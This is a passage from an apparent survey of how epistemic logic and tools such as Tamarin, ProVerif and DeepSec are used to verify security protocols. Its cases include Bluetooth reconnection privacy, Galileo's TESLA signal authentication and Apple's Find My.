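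To check privacy, the tools compare two versions of a protocol, such as one in which Alice votes yes and one in which she votes no. The versions are trace equivalent if every run of either has a counterpart in the other that looks the same to the attacker, Eve. In a system containing the runs of both versions, this holds exactly when Eve never knows which version is running. Trace equivalence therefore expresses ¬K_E, under an indistinguishability relation in which Eve can compare messages but not break ciphers.

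| Question | Formula | How a tool can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Can the attacker obtain m? | X_E has_E(m) | One run at a time |
| Did Alice really send what Bob accepted? | φ ⇒ K_B ψ, where φ depends only on Bob's state | One run at a time, without K_B |
| Can the attacker tell how Alice voted? | K_E φ | By comparing runs |

DeepSec decides trace equivalence, but only for a limited number of sessions. ProVerif and Tamarin can handle any number by checking a stricter condition, diff-equivalence, which requires two versions of a protocol to match at every step. If diff-equivalence holds, the attacker cannot tell the versions apart. If it fails, there may still be no real attack.

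*Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (Jangid, Engelmann and Lin, 2026) examines how Bluetooth and Wi-Fi Direct devices reconnect to partners they have already met. It uses Tamarin rather than DeepSec because Tamarin does not limit the number of sessions. Suppose someone's speaker sends a message containing n and a hash of n and k, the secret that the speaker shares with its partners. An attacker records the message and replays it near a stranger's phone. If the phone responds, it has paired with the speaker, so its owner probably lives with the speaker's owner. A check of explicit possession does not detect this leak, because the attacker never obtains k.

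Jangid and colleagues propose that devices respond the same way whether or not they recognise a message, reject replays, and time responses to detect a relay from far away. Their Tamarin models support the redesigned protocols, and the two organisations responsible for the standards have agreed with the proposed solutions. The models test indirectly whether an attacker can link two sessions to one device, using three conditions that together rule this out. Only one of these conditions requires comparing runs.

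### TESLA on Galileo satellites

Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, adopted a version of TESLA in 2024 so that receivers can recognise fake signals. *Formally Verifying the Newest Versions of the GNSS-centric TESLA Protocol* (Boureanu and Wesemeyer, 2025) analyses this version in Tamarin. A one-way function computes each key from the next key and a timestamp. The satellite signs the first key, and a receiver that misses one key can compute it from a later one, so losing a packet no longer stops authentication.

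The Tamarin model has about 800 lines and 19 lemmas, of which eleven check that the model behaves as intended and eight concern security. With a search strategy that Boureanu and Wesemeyer supplied, Tamarin proved all 19 in about 70 minutes on a laptop. If clocks agree and the satellite's private key stays secret, receivers accept only messages that a satellite sent, and reject altered or late ones. An attacker can still replay a message while receivers still accept it.

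Tamarin sets no general limit on sessions, but this proof had to be limited to chains of five messages, two satellites and four chains per satellite. Tamarin could not handle chains of arbitrary length because it does not support induction over the natural numbers in the model. It also has no continuous clock, so the model represents time as a sequence of distinct timestamps. The MCMAS-X study covered up to 320 packets, but in a single session with an intruder that could do only what its rules listed. Boureanu and Wesemeyer used Tamarin's full Dolev-Yao attacker.

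None of their lemmas has a knowledge operator for the receiver. But their authentication lemma is the counterpart of formula 1 in the MCMAS-X study, so by the argument above it also gives the result about the receiver's knowledge. They overlook both the MCMAS-X study and the work of Broadfoot and Lowe when they write that nobody had formally verified even the early versions of TESLA.

### Defining and verifying

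Pucella judged in 2013 that epistemic logic had succeeded several times in defining security properties and somewhat less often in verifying them. One reason was that tools often replaced knowledge properties with safety properties that were easier to check. Halpern and colleagues agreed in 2017 that attempts to base protocol analysis on knowledge had "not been all that successful", but they blamed the particular logics used. They also argued that designers could no longer express their intuitions about belief and trust in tools such as model checkers.

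If Pucella's judgement concerns logics with an explicit knowledge operator K_i, later work supports it. The Galileo, Find My and Bluetooth studies all used Tamarin, and none needed such a logic. The judgement fits less well if verification includes methods that use the concept of knowledge under another name. An equivalence check, for example, tests what an attacker knows, and in the Bluetooth case this kind of analysis led to design changes that the standards bodies accepted.

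Equivalence is still harder to check than secrecy. Sundararajan and Rithwik proved 10 of their 12 lemmas about Find My, but the other two, about its changing symmetric keys, timed out. They did not verify that an attacker cannot tell devices apart, which is central to Apple's claim that nobody can use the system for tracking. Tamarin's mode for such comparisons required too much manual work and was hard to use, and their model gave the attacker every agent's name.

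The lack of a K operator matters less for secrecy. Suppose a protocol must guarantee K_A ¬X_E has_E(m) whenever Alice has reached a certain stage. If her local state shows that she has reached it, the analyst can drop K_A and prove an ordinary secrecy lemma.
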